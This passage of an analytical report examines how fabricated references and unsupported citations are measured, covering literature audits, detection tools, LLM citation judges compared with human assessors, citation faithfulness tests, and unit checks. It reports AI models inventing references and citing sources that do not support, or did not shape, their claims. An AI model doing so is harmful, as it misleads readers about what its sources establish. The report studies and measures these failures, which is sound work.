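Of those 30, 13 cited works that do not exist. The other 17 attached at least one invented author to a real title, so a program that checks only titles would have missed them. The collection therefore contains 13, 30 or at least 225 hallucinated references, depending on the definition. The ratio of 17 to 13 may not be typical, because the researchers searched more widely for wrong authors than for missing titles.

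Sakai and colleagues used a different definition. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they could find no corresponding paper, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the title and the page numbers, matched no reliable source. Their program flagged candidates in 2,950 papers. After checking by hand, they confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 of those papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. In both studies, people cleared about nine in ten of the candidates the software flagged.

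### Two audits of PubMed Central

In May 2026 two teams published much larger audits, both covering PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues looked for individual fabricated references and reported 4,046 in a letter in *The Lancet*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the number of hallucinated references without trying to identify each one. Their estimates were 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025, and 146,932 across PubMed Central and three preprint archives for all of 2025.

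The details of the Lancet audit below come from Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 2.47 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, January 2023 to February 2026 | A random 10% of PubMed Central papers from 2020 to 2025 (374,807 papers), plus arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN |
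| References | 125.6 million extracted, 97.1 million checked | 19.2 million from PubMed Central, 111 million in all |
| Inclusion rule | The reference must carry a PubMed identifier | Any reference, except unmatched ones that a language model considers non-academic |
| Matching rule | Compare the reference with the record for its identifier, filter the mismatches, then search four databases | Search for the title in two databases, then in Google Scholar |
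| Definition | A reference that passes the mismatch filters and appears in none of the four databases | The number of unmatched titles above the rate before language models came into wide use |
| Result for PubMed Central | 4,046 over the whole period | 8,140 in August 2025 |

The Lancet total covers almost 38 months, or about 108 fabricated references a month. Zhao and colleagues' figure for a single month is about 75 times that, partly because the Lancet average includes 2023, when such references were rare. For the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues put the rate for August 2025 at 0.27% of references. At about 51 references per paper, that is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times Topaz and colleagues' rate.

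The size of the corpus cannot explain a gap in rates, but it does affect how reliable the 8,140 figure is. In an average month the 10% sample has fewer than 300,000 references, and 0.27% of those is under 1,000. The researchers must therefore have multiplied the sample's count by about ten, which also multiplies any error in it.

The inclusion rule could matter a great deal. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so any PubMed identifier in a reference to it must belong to another paper or to nothing. Many invented references probably have no identifier, which would put them among the 28.5 million that Topaz and colleagues left out. If the Lancet audit detected every fabricated reference it checked, about 1.1% of the excluded references would have to be fabricated to close the gap. That rate is high but not absurd, since Zhao and colleagues estimate 1.91% for all references on SSRN, an archive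 used mainly by social scientists. Neither team measured the rate among the excluded references. The rule itself is also in some doubt, because *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes it as requiring either a DOI or a PubMed identifier.

The matching rule could also contribute to the gap. Each filter that keeps real references from being flagged can also let fabricated ones through, and Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated the system's precision (the share of flagged references that really are fabricated) but not its recall (the share of fabricated references that it flags). But to explain the whole gap, the system would have had to miss about 95% of the fabricated references it checked, which seems unlikely for a method that searches four databases.

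The two definitions are more alike than they first appear. Both require a title that the databases do not contain, so both miss real titles with invented authors. But the counts differ, because Zhao and colleagues include anything that made references harder to match after 2022, such as the newest papers citing new works that databases may not have added yet. Such causes would have to account for nearly all of the estimated excess to close the gap. Zhao and colleagues have evidence against that, since the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. On arXiv, it also rose most in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, but they did not run this comparison on PubMed Central.

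The inclusion rule therefore seems the most promising explanation, but that is still a guess. Someone could test it by running Zhao and colleagues' title search separately on references with and without PubMed identifiers. Both audits found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

### Judgment in a yes-or-no question

Zhao and colleagues chose to study references because their existence is unambiguous: "A cited reference exists or it does not." That is a fair description of the works themselves, leaving aside editions and translations. But their program can only test whether a title resembles something in a database, and designing that test required several decisions.

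A rule based on title similarity matched 95.1% of references and left 4.9% unmatched. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove unmatched references that were unlikely to be academic, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar, where a reference passed if the search returned a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

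If those percentages hold for all 111 million references, the language model's decisions removed about 2.9 million of them, nearly 20 times the number that the researchers estimate to be hallucinated in 2025. The researchers warn that other teams' use of language models might introduce biases specific to the model. They use GPT-4o-mini more narrowly, to decide what kind of source a reference describes and not whether the source exists. That is still a judgment, and a different model or prompt would presumably have classified some references differently.

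Comparing with earlier years partly protects the estimate from the choice of matching threshold. Suppose a loose threshold leaves 0.5% of references unmatched in 2022 and 0.8% in 2025, while a strict one leaves 1.0% and 1.3%. The excess is 0.3 percentage points either way. This works as long as ordinary errors stay about as common as before. However, the method cannot identify which references are hallucinated, and Zhao and colleagues say they use the term for the estimated excess, not for individual references. An editor deciding about one author's paper therefore needs a different kind of check.

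### One mistake in ten thousand

A checker that wrongly flags one real reference in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 9,700 in a set of 97.1 million, more than twice the 4,046 fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues reported. Even if all 4,046 were fabricated and the checker found every one, about 70% of its flags would be wrong.

Topaz and colleagues' system did far better than that. CIDRAP gives its precision as 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged are probably real works, or roughly one wrong flag for every 270,000 references checked. The team needed several filters to reach that precision, including an AI step that separated fabrications from harmless discrepancies such as informally abbreviated titles.

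The 91% deserves some caution. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence, notes that the team validated the approach on 500 records but published few details of the method. Flemyng argues that confidence in the result should depend on how the team designed and tested the AI system more than on the headline number. (The article gives the total as 4,406, apparently by swapping two digits.)

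If the organisers in the conference study had punished every paper with a candidate reference, without people checking the flags, they would have punished 2,655 papers in which Sakai and colleagues confirmed no hallucinated reference. Acting only on papers with four or more candidates would have worked better, since 59 of those 77 papers did contain a hallucinated reference, but it would have missed the other 236 papers that had one. Sakai and colleagues recommend treating three or four candidates as a reason to look more closely.

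### Five detection tools

Badalova and Mayr tested five publicly available tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
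| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it also flagged half of the sound references. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the sound references than of the problem ones, so on this test it was no better than chance. A program that flagged all 104 references would have been right 32% of the time. HalRef is designed for papers in the ACL format, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

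This is a small test, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document. The problems also include wrong DOIs and mismatched venues as well as works that do not seem to exist, so a tool that checks only for missing works would score badly even if it detected those well.

In another respect, the test makes the tools look better than they would in practice. Almost a third of its references had problems, far more than in most published papers. If RefChecker kept the same error rates on a collection where 0.27% of references are fabricated, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, it would flag nearly 200 real references for every fabricated one. That is manageable for an author checking a single bibliography before submission, because looking up 20 flagged references takes perhaps an hour, but not for an editor with a thousand submissions.

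### What happens to the authors

Conferences and archives have begun to impose penalties. Final checks for ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers, according to Badalova and Mayr, and the organisers issued a statement on desk-rejecting such papers (rejecting them without review). Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and that some computing-education venues list them as grounds for desk rejection. The ACM's policy allows retraction when the use of AI damages the integrity of a paper's content. One journal does not let authors resubmit a paper after finding fabricated references in it.

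Most authors have faced no consequences so far. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers with fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists.

People also disagree about what the penalty should be. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, argued in a commentary on the Lancet letter that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the penalty should depend on how much the paper's results rely on the citation. Topaz similarly thinks a correction may be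 enough for one or two incidental references, which is all that 91% of the affected papers had.

Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, partly because an author can pick up an invented reference without using AI. Google Scholar lists a non-existent 2024 ACL paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", and other papers already cite it. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced another non-existent work, on education, to papers apparently published in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Tay, writing for the Singapore Management University library, also cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copied bibliography entries without checking them.

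This is a good argument against treating a phantom reference as proof that an author used AI. It is less convincing as a complete defence, because someone who cites a work that does not exist cannot have read it, wherever the reference came from. Bauchner and Rivara's rule therefore makes some sense once a person has confirmed that the work does not exist, but applying it to the raw output of the tools that Badalova and Mayr tested would be reckless.

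### Are fabricated references becoming rarer?

Published counts of fabricated references were still rising when the data ended. Topaz and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a computing-education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

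On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". That may be right, since newer models often search for sources before citing them, but the counts above cannot confirm it because they include no papers published after April 2026. Topaz and colleagues put the usual delay between submission and publication at 100 to 200 days, so even the most recent papers they counted mostly reflect how people were writing in 2025. In law, however, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that free and cheap models are probably not hallucinating fewer citations than before.

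A lower measured rate would not settle the question either, because an invented reference can start to pass the check once enough authors have copied it. Google Scholar creates records for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these records match no real publication. Their own procedure accepts a title if several papers have cited it.

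## Does the source support the claim?

A cited paper can be real and on the right subject but still not support the sentence that cites it. A citation-support check compares the sentence with the text of its source to find such cases. Language models now do much of this checking, because a single AI research report can draw on hundreds of web pages.

Support is different from truth. If an encyclopedia gives the wrong year for a battle and a report repeats the mistake, the encyclopedia supports a false claim. A true claim fails the check if its source doesn't mention it.

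### Entailment and attribution

Many automatic support checks use textual entailment, testing whether the source entails the claim. One text entails another if a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is very probably true. "All three judges voted for the Danish film" entails "The Danish film got at least two votes". It doesn't entail "The Danish film won the prize", because the audience might also have voted.

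*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a related standard for AI-written text, called "attributable to identified sources". A claim s meets the standard for a source P when a "generic hearer" would agree, "with a chosen level of confidence", that "According to P, s". Someone still has to choose the level of confidence, and real readers have to judge what a generic hearer would agree to.

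The standard applies to what a sentence means in its context. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25. The claim to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968. A reader has to subtract the dates and assume that "his debut solo album" means Harrison's, but would probably accept the claim.

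Rashkin and colleagues had nine trained annotators apply the standard to the output of several systems, with five people rating each item. Pairs of annotators agreed on attribution 88% to 92% of the time. Two of the researchers also rated 50 items from each of two datasets. The annotators agreed with the researchers less often than with each other, 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for answers to questions. Most of the disputes over answers concerned names. In one case, the annotators accepted a claim about John Mayer that the researchers did not, because the source described the charity work of "mayer".

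### From a report to a verdict

A program that checks a whole report first splits it into claims. A ten-sentence summary with one wrong detail scores 0% if the whole summary counts as one claim, and 90% if each sentence counts as a separate claim. Checking each sentence separately shows where a mistake is, but Rashkin and colleagues chose to check whole summaries because two sentences can each match an article but mislead when they appear together, for example in the wrong order.

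The program then has to restore missing context. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) found in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* that the AI model Command-R+ usually attaches its citations to very short phrases, with a median of four tokens (words or parts of words). One example is the word "tallest". Nobody can check that word until someone expands it into a claim such as "the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world". Someone else might expand it into "the tallest penguin that ever lived", which the same source may not support.

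A cited page can run to thousands of words, so the next choice is which passage to check. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) cut web pages into pieces of at most 150 words, because most of the programs they tested could read no more than 512. If the evidence for a claim is split between two pieces, the claim may fail on both. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) trim each page to 5,000 characters before a language model rates its relevance, so text beyond that point doesn't affect the rating.

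When the program compares a claim with a passage, the verdict can depend on how much background knowledge the program is allowed to use. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the source doesn't mention that these three films make up the trilogy, and it specifies the theatrical edition only for the first.

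Designers also differ on whether a check may combine sources. Suppose a report cites two pages for "The firm has offices in Oslo and Lima", and one page mentions only the Oslo office and the other only the Lima office. The claim passes if the program combines the pages, as the standard of Rashkin and colleagues allows. Onweller and colleagues score a claim against each page separately, so a strict judge would fail this claim twice.

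A report may also leave out a source's qualifications, for example by saying that a drug helps people when the source says only that it "may" help or that it helped mice. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to mark an output as not fully attributable if it leaves out important context or changes even slight details. A more lenient designer might pass any claim that gets the main point right.

### One claim under three rules

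Suppose a report claims that "a four-day week made staff at the Leeds office more productive." The page it cites contains this passage: "During the six-month trial of a four-day week, staff at the Leeds office closed 8% more cases per hour. The gain may be due to the two managers who joined that spring."

| Rule | Reasoning | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the claim if the source reports the same basic finding | The office tried a four-day week, and output per hour rose | Full support |
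| Split the claim into parts and grade it by how many hold | Staff became more productive, but the passage doesn't establish that the four-day week was the cause | Partial support |
| Pass the claim only if all of it follows and no important context is missing | The claim leaves out the new managers and presents a possible effect as a fact | No support |

Nobody has misread the passage. The first rule might suit a journalist collecting examples of four-day weeks, and the third would suit an employer deciding whether to introduce one. Under all three rules, closing more cases per hour also counts as being more productive, which someone who cares about the quality of the work might dispute.

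### Citation precision and recall

To score a whole answer, researchers usually combine the verdicts into two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, so it falls when a system adds useless citations. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations support, so it falls when a system leaves citations out.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running evaluation in which research teams try their systems on the same questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the human assessors. In a small example from the paper, the first sentence of a three-sentence answer cites a passage that partly supports it, the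 second cites one that fully supports it, and the third cites nothing.

Precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 citations = 0.75

Recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 sentences = 0.5

If partial support earned nothing, precision would be 0.5 and recall 0.33. If it earned a full point, they would be 1 and 0.67.

How a check treats uncited sentences matters just as much. TREC counts them as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because writers often use one reference for several sentences. If a three-sentence paragraph has one citation at the end and the source supports all three sentences, TREC gives it 33% recall and Onweller and colleagues give it a perfect score. If the source supports only the last sentence, TREC gives the paragraph 100% precision, while Onweller and colleagues pass one claim out of three.

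### Working links and weak support

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. They scored each citation separately on whether the page loaded, whether it was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. A language model gave the last two scores. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Supports the claim |
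| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked, so checking only the links would not have revealed its unsupported claims.

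Onweller and colleagues call the last score "factual accuracy", but a claim scores 0 if the source contradicts it, omits it, or leaves the judge uncertain. GPT-5.4's 47.7% therefore doesn't mean that half of its claims were false. The small gaps between models may not mean much, because each model seems to have answered only about 30 research questions. The paper describes 130, but each model's rate of producing a usable report is a multiple of one-thirtieth.

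Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the models could search. GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% with at most 2 tool calls to 17% with up to 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers attribute this to information overload, but it could also come partly from their rule about uncited sentences. If more searching leads to longer reports with more sentences between citations, the program will attach more sentences to sources that were never meant to support them. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

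### GPT-4o against human assessors

The language models that give these verdicts need testing too. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with NIST's human assessors on the answers 45 submitted systems gave to 36 questions. The assessors read a sentence and the passage it cited, then judged whether the passage gave full, partial or no support. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the budget covered checking only the first, so a sentence got no credit for support from the others.

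For 22 of the questions, the assessors worked from scratch and made 6,742 judgments. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's verdict and could change it, which produced another 4,165 judgments. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same grade 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch and 72% when they could edit its verdict. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.33 and 0.57 respectively when calculated from the published percentages.

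Most of the disagreements involved partial support. In one case, the answer claimed that Taylor Swift's understanding of relationships had evolved as she matured, making her "less naive and more discerning". The cited article quoted a source who called her "way less naive" after a break-up. The assessor's label was "no support" and GPT-4o's was "partial support". Both labels seem defensible, since the article supports a few words of the sentence but not its general point.

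Earlier programs had the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested seven of them on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that people had already graded. The best, an entailment model called AutoAIS, scored fully supported statements above unsupported ones about 93% of the time, but partially supported statements above unsupported ones only 74% of the time.

Thakur and colleagues then asked an independent human judge to reassess 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the first assessor had disagreed. The judge sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor, by 51% to 31% for pairs that the assessor had graded from scratch and by 52% to 37% for edited pairs. In the remaining cases, the judge picked the grade that neither had chosen.

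This is a good reason not to treat the first assessor's verdict as the truth, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right. When GPT-4o and the first assessor disagreed, GPT-4o had given the higher grade about 70% of the time. The independent judge was lenient, choosing full support for half of the pairs, and a lenient judge would tend to side with GPT-4o whichever was right. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o much more than the independent judge did, so agreement from a second language model may only mean that the two models judge in similar ways.

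### Better judging or anchoring?

The rise from 56% to 72% may have occurred because GPT-4o's verdicts led the assessors to reread passages they had read too quickly. Or the assessors may have anchored on those verdicts, staying close to the first answer they saw. Easier questions could also account for part of the rise, because no pair went through both procedures.

Disagreements involving partial support fell from about 37% of all pairs to about 20%, but the share of pairs where one side chose full support and the other chose none stayed between 7% and 8%. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and so chose no support when they should have chosen full. If seeing GPT-4o's verdicts had led them to find that text, there should have been fewer pairs where the assessor chose none and GPT-4o chose full, but the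 share of such pairs rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.3%.

That looks more like anchoring. The assessors seem to have accepted GPT-4o's verdict on borderline pairs and overruled it when they thought it was plainly wrong. This doesn't necessarily make the borderline verdicts worse, since some of those pairs may have no single right answer, but it means the 72% shouldn't count as independent confirmation of GPT-4o. Showing assessors some deliberately wrong verdicts would be a much better test.

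### Eight newer judges

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight newer language models as judges. They produced a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. Each judge rated the report's 624 pairs of claims and sources on both relevance and support, making 1,248 decisions. For example, one claim described a Taylor series as a "finite sum of terms" and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum, so the source is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

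To create the reference labels, six language models voted on every decision. A human then reviewed the votes and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed.

The judges' F1 scores for support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that are right with the share of good citations the judge passes. The margins of error all overlapped, so the test couldn't show that any judge was better than the others, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

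The judges differed more in the kind of mistake they made. By the reference labels, about 115 of the 624 sources supported their claims. GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 21 of these good citations (18%), and GPT-OSS-120B rejected about 54 (47%). The judges were much better at catching planted errors. They caught from about 86% of the subtlest kinds to nearly 100% of claims that reversed the truth.

If the judge that Onweller and colleagues used was strict in the same way, their support scores are too low. For example, a judge that rejects 18% of good citations and accepts no bad ones would give a score of 54% to a model whose true rate was about 66%. The size of the correction is uncertain, because the judge may make different mistakes on a report full of planted errors than on an ordinary one.

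Relevance produced 263 of the 378 disputed cases, though it should have been the easier question. This is partly because the instructions are ambiguous. The judge has to decide whether the page discusses the same topic, but also whether it provides "supporting information for the claims", so a judge could follow the instructions and still fail the calculus textbook. A more capable model wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

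Another weakness of the labels is that the top scorers, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, were among the six models that voted on them. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't drive their findings, partly because the cases settled by the human reviewer provide a separate comparison. In those cases, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.78. However, the reviewer had seen the models' votes, which may have influenced these labels too.

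### What entailment leaves out

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that entailment alone is a poor measure of citation quality. Some sentences need no citation because they repeat the user's question, draw a conclusion from earlier sentences or admit that the system found no answer. In the answers that people annotated for the paper, 13% of sentences drew on something other than the retrieved sources. A check that expects a source for every sentence penalises a system for such sentences.

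Entailment also doesn't depend on the quality of the source. A science-fiction film script that explains inertia can entail a claim about inertia as well as a physics textbook can. A source that supports half of a sentence gets the lowest precision score, even if no better source exists and a reader would rather have it than nothing.

Xu and colleagues had people rate the citations in 1,200 answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The raters could see all the passages the system had retrieved, including those it hadn't cited. On single sentences, AutoAIS's verdicts correlated at 0.41 with the human ratings. An entailment-style check that used GPT-4o reached 0.61, and CiteEval's own program, which also used GPT-4o, reached 0.73. More than half of the improvement over AutoAIS therefore didn't depend on CiteEval's new criteria, and probably came from GPT-4o being a much stronger model.

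The comparison also favours CiteEval, because its program and the human raters followed the same guidelines, which cover redundant citations and the credibility of sources. The results are good evidence that entailment misses things those guidelines reward, but not that it is bad at measuring support. Entailment is still usable for checking whether a source backs a sentence, but it isn't enough for an editor who wants the best available source.

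### Stable rankings and disputed verdicts

Disputes over individual verdicts may not matter much to someone who only wants to know which system cites best. A judge's random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of sentences, and a judge who is equally lenient to every system doesn't change the ranking.

Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the human assessors ranked the 45 submissions in a similar order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of submissions that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.79 and 0.89, depending on the measure and on how the assessors worked. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.79 means the two rankings agree on about nine pairs in ten. When the researchers compared scores for single questions instead of averages, tau fell to between 0.47 and 0.67. Upadhyay and colleagues saw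 the same pattern a year later with another judge, GPT-OSS 120B.

This is a strong defence of using automatic judges to compare systems, but it doesn't extend to the scores themselves. On the pairs that assessors graded from scratch, GPT-4o's verdicts average 0.64 and the assessors' average 0.53. A company that advertised the share of its citations that hold up could gain 11 percentage points by choosing GPT-4o as the judge.

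Changing the scoring rule can also change the rankings, even when the judge stays the same. Xu and colleagues scored 12 models under a strict rule, which penalizes a sentence that needs a citation but has none, and a lenient rule, which leaves uncited sentences out of the score. GPT-4o came first under the lenient rule and Llama-3-70b under the strict one. LongCite-8B, a model trained specifically to cite, scored 0.85 under the lenient rule and 0.56 under the strict one. Kendall's tau between the two rankings works out to about 0.6, lower than the tau between GPT-4o and the human assessors at TREC. The two studies ranked different systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the rule for uncited sentences can matter at least as much as the choice of judge.

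A stable ranking is also little help to a reader who wants to know whether one particular citation holds up.

### Support and faithfulness

A source can support a claim even if the model didn't use the source to produce it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the source supports the claim and also causally influenced it. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms this. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have generated the answer from its training and then found a page that agreed. A support check would pass the citation in both cases, so it can't establish that the citation is faithful.

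Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+ by tampering with its sources. They first collected its answers and citations for a set of ordinary questions. Then they took a phrase that the model had cited a source for, added it to a different document, and asked the question again with that document among the sources. In one case, after they added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that text as evidence that Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films.

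When the added phrase was in an unrelated document, the model cited that document for the phrase 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. These figures exclude cases where the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

Command-R+ cited 57% of the altered documents. Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, because nobody knows the share for ordinary citations. The experiment suggests that Command-R+ often chose citations by matching words. It doesn't prove that the answers came from the model's memory, because the model usually had genuine sources available too.

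How much faithfulness matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to know who played Apollo Creed only needs a source that supports the answer. A company whose assistant answers questions about its refund policy needs faithfulness too, because a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old policy after the company changes the document.

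## Do the numbers and units agree?

Many claims that need a source contain numbers. Suppose a report says that a power station emitted 3.2 million tons of carbon dioxide last year, and the source it cites says 2.9 million tonnes. If the author meant American tons of 907 kilograms, the claim is right, because 3.2 million of them make 2.9 million tonnes. If the author meant British tons of 1,016 kilograms, the claim is 12% too high. A program can do either conversion correctly, but somebody has to tell it which ton to use.

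### The mechanical part

Dimensional analysis is the part of unit checking that needs almost no judgment. The International System of Units (SI) has seven base quantities: time, length, mass, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. The dimension of any other quantity is a list of seven exponents, one for each base quantity. Speed is length divided by time, so its exponents are 1 for length, −1 for time and 0 for the rest. Energy has 1 for mass, 2 for length and −2 for time, because a joule is a kg m² s⁻² (NIST's *SP 330*, the American edition of the official SI Brochure). Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Two quantities can be added or equated only if their lists match.

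Suppose a model gives d = v/(2a) as the stopping distance of a car that brakes steadily from speed v with deceleration a. If we write units as exponents of length and time, v is (1, −1) and a is (1, −2). Dividing v by a gives (0, 1), which is a time, but a distance is (1, 0), so the formula must be wrong. The correct formula is d = v²/(2a). The units of v² are (2, −2), and subtracting (1, −2) gives (1, 0), a distance.

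A formula that passes a dimensional check can still be wrong. For example, d = v²/a gives twice the right distance because it is missing a 2 in the denominator, but it passes because the 2 has no dimension. The check also doesn't account for the size of units. A speed of 25 metres per second is 90 kilometres per hour, but a report that gives it as 25 kilometres per hour still passes.

### Quantities that share a dimension

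Torque, the turning force of a wrench or an engine, has the same dimensions as energy, because both are a force multiplied by a distance. A program that compares only dimensions would therefore accept a sum of an engine's torque and the energy in its fuel. It would also treat hertz and becquerels as interchangeable. A NIST diagram gives both as 1/s, but the hertz measures frequency and the becquerel measures radioactive decay.

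To reject such mixtures, a checker needs a second label for each quantity, which measurement scientists call its kind. The standard definition is in *kind of quantity*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology maintained by JCGM, a joint committee of measurement organisations. It defines a kind as what mutually comparable quantities have in common. According to the entry, the division into kinds is "to some extent arbitrary", and torque and energy are of different kinds "by convention".

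According to the same entry, people generally consider diameter, circumference and wavelength to be one kind, length. A checker that used this grouping would accept adding a pipe's diameter to its circumference. That sum makes sense to someone buying tape to go around the pipe and across its end, but in most reports it is probably a mistake. The designer has to decide how finely to divide the kinds. A finer division catches more errors but also rejects more legitimate sums.

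Pure numbers are especially hard to tell apart by their units. A count of molecules and a mass fraction both have 0 for every dimensional exponent, but nobody should add them. The wording of the international reference for units, BIPM's *SI Brochure* (2019), is also still changing, and its 2024 update revised the descriptions of angles and of quantities with the unit one.

### Which unit did the author mean?

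Some expressions have several ordinary readings, and a converter needs to know which one the author meant.

| Expression | One reading | Another reading | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gallon | 3.79 litres (US) | 4.55 litres (imperial) | The author's country |
| A calorie | 4.184 joules | 4,184 joules, on food labels | The field |
| 10 °C | A temperature, 50 °F | A rise, 18 °F | The rest of the sentence |
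| A 4% rate "rises by 1%" | To 4.04% | To 5%, a rise of one percentage point | The original data |
| A tonne of carbon emissions | A tonne of carbon, or 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide | A tonne of carbon dioxide | The source's definitions |
| Pay rises 5% while prices rise 3% | 5%, in nominal terms | About 1.9%, after inflation | Whether the author adjusted the figures |

*Modelling Expressions of Physical Quantities* explains that dimensional analysis assumes a natural zero, as length has, while Celsius and Fahrenheit assign zero to different temperatures. A program that always converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 would therefore turn 2 °C of global warming into nearly 36 °F.

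With carbon, both readings are masses, so checking the dimension or the kind of quantity won't reveal a mix-up. NIST similarly advises writers who use the mole, the unit for amount of substance, to name the substance, preferably by its chemical formula.

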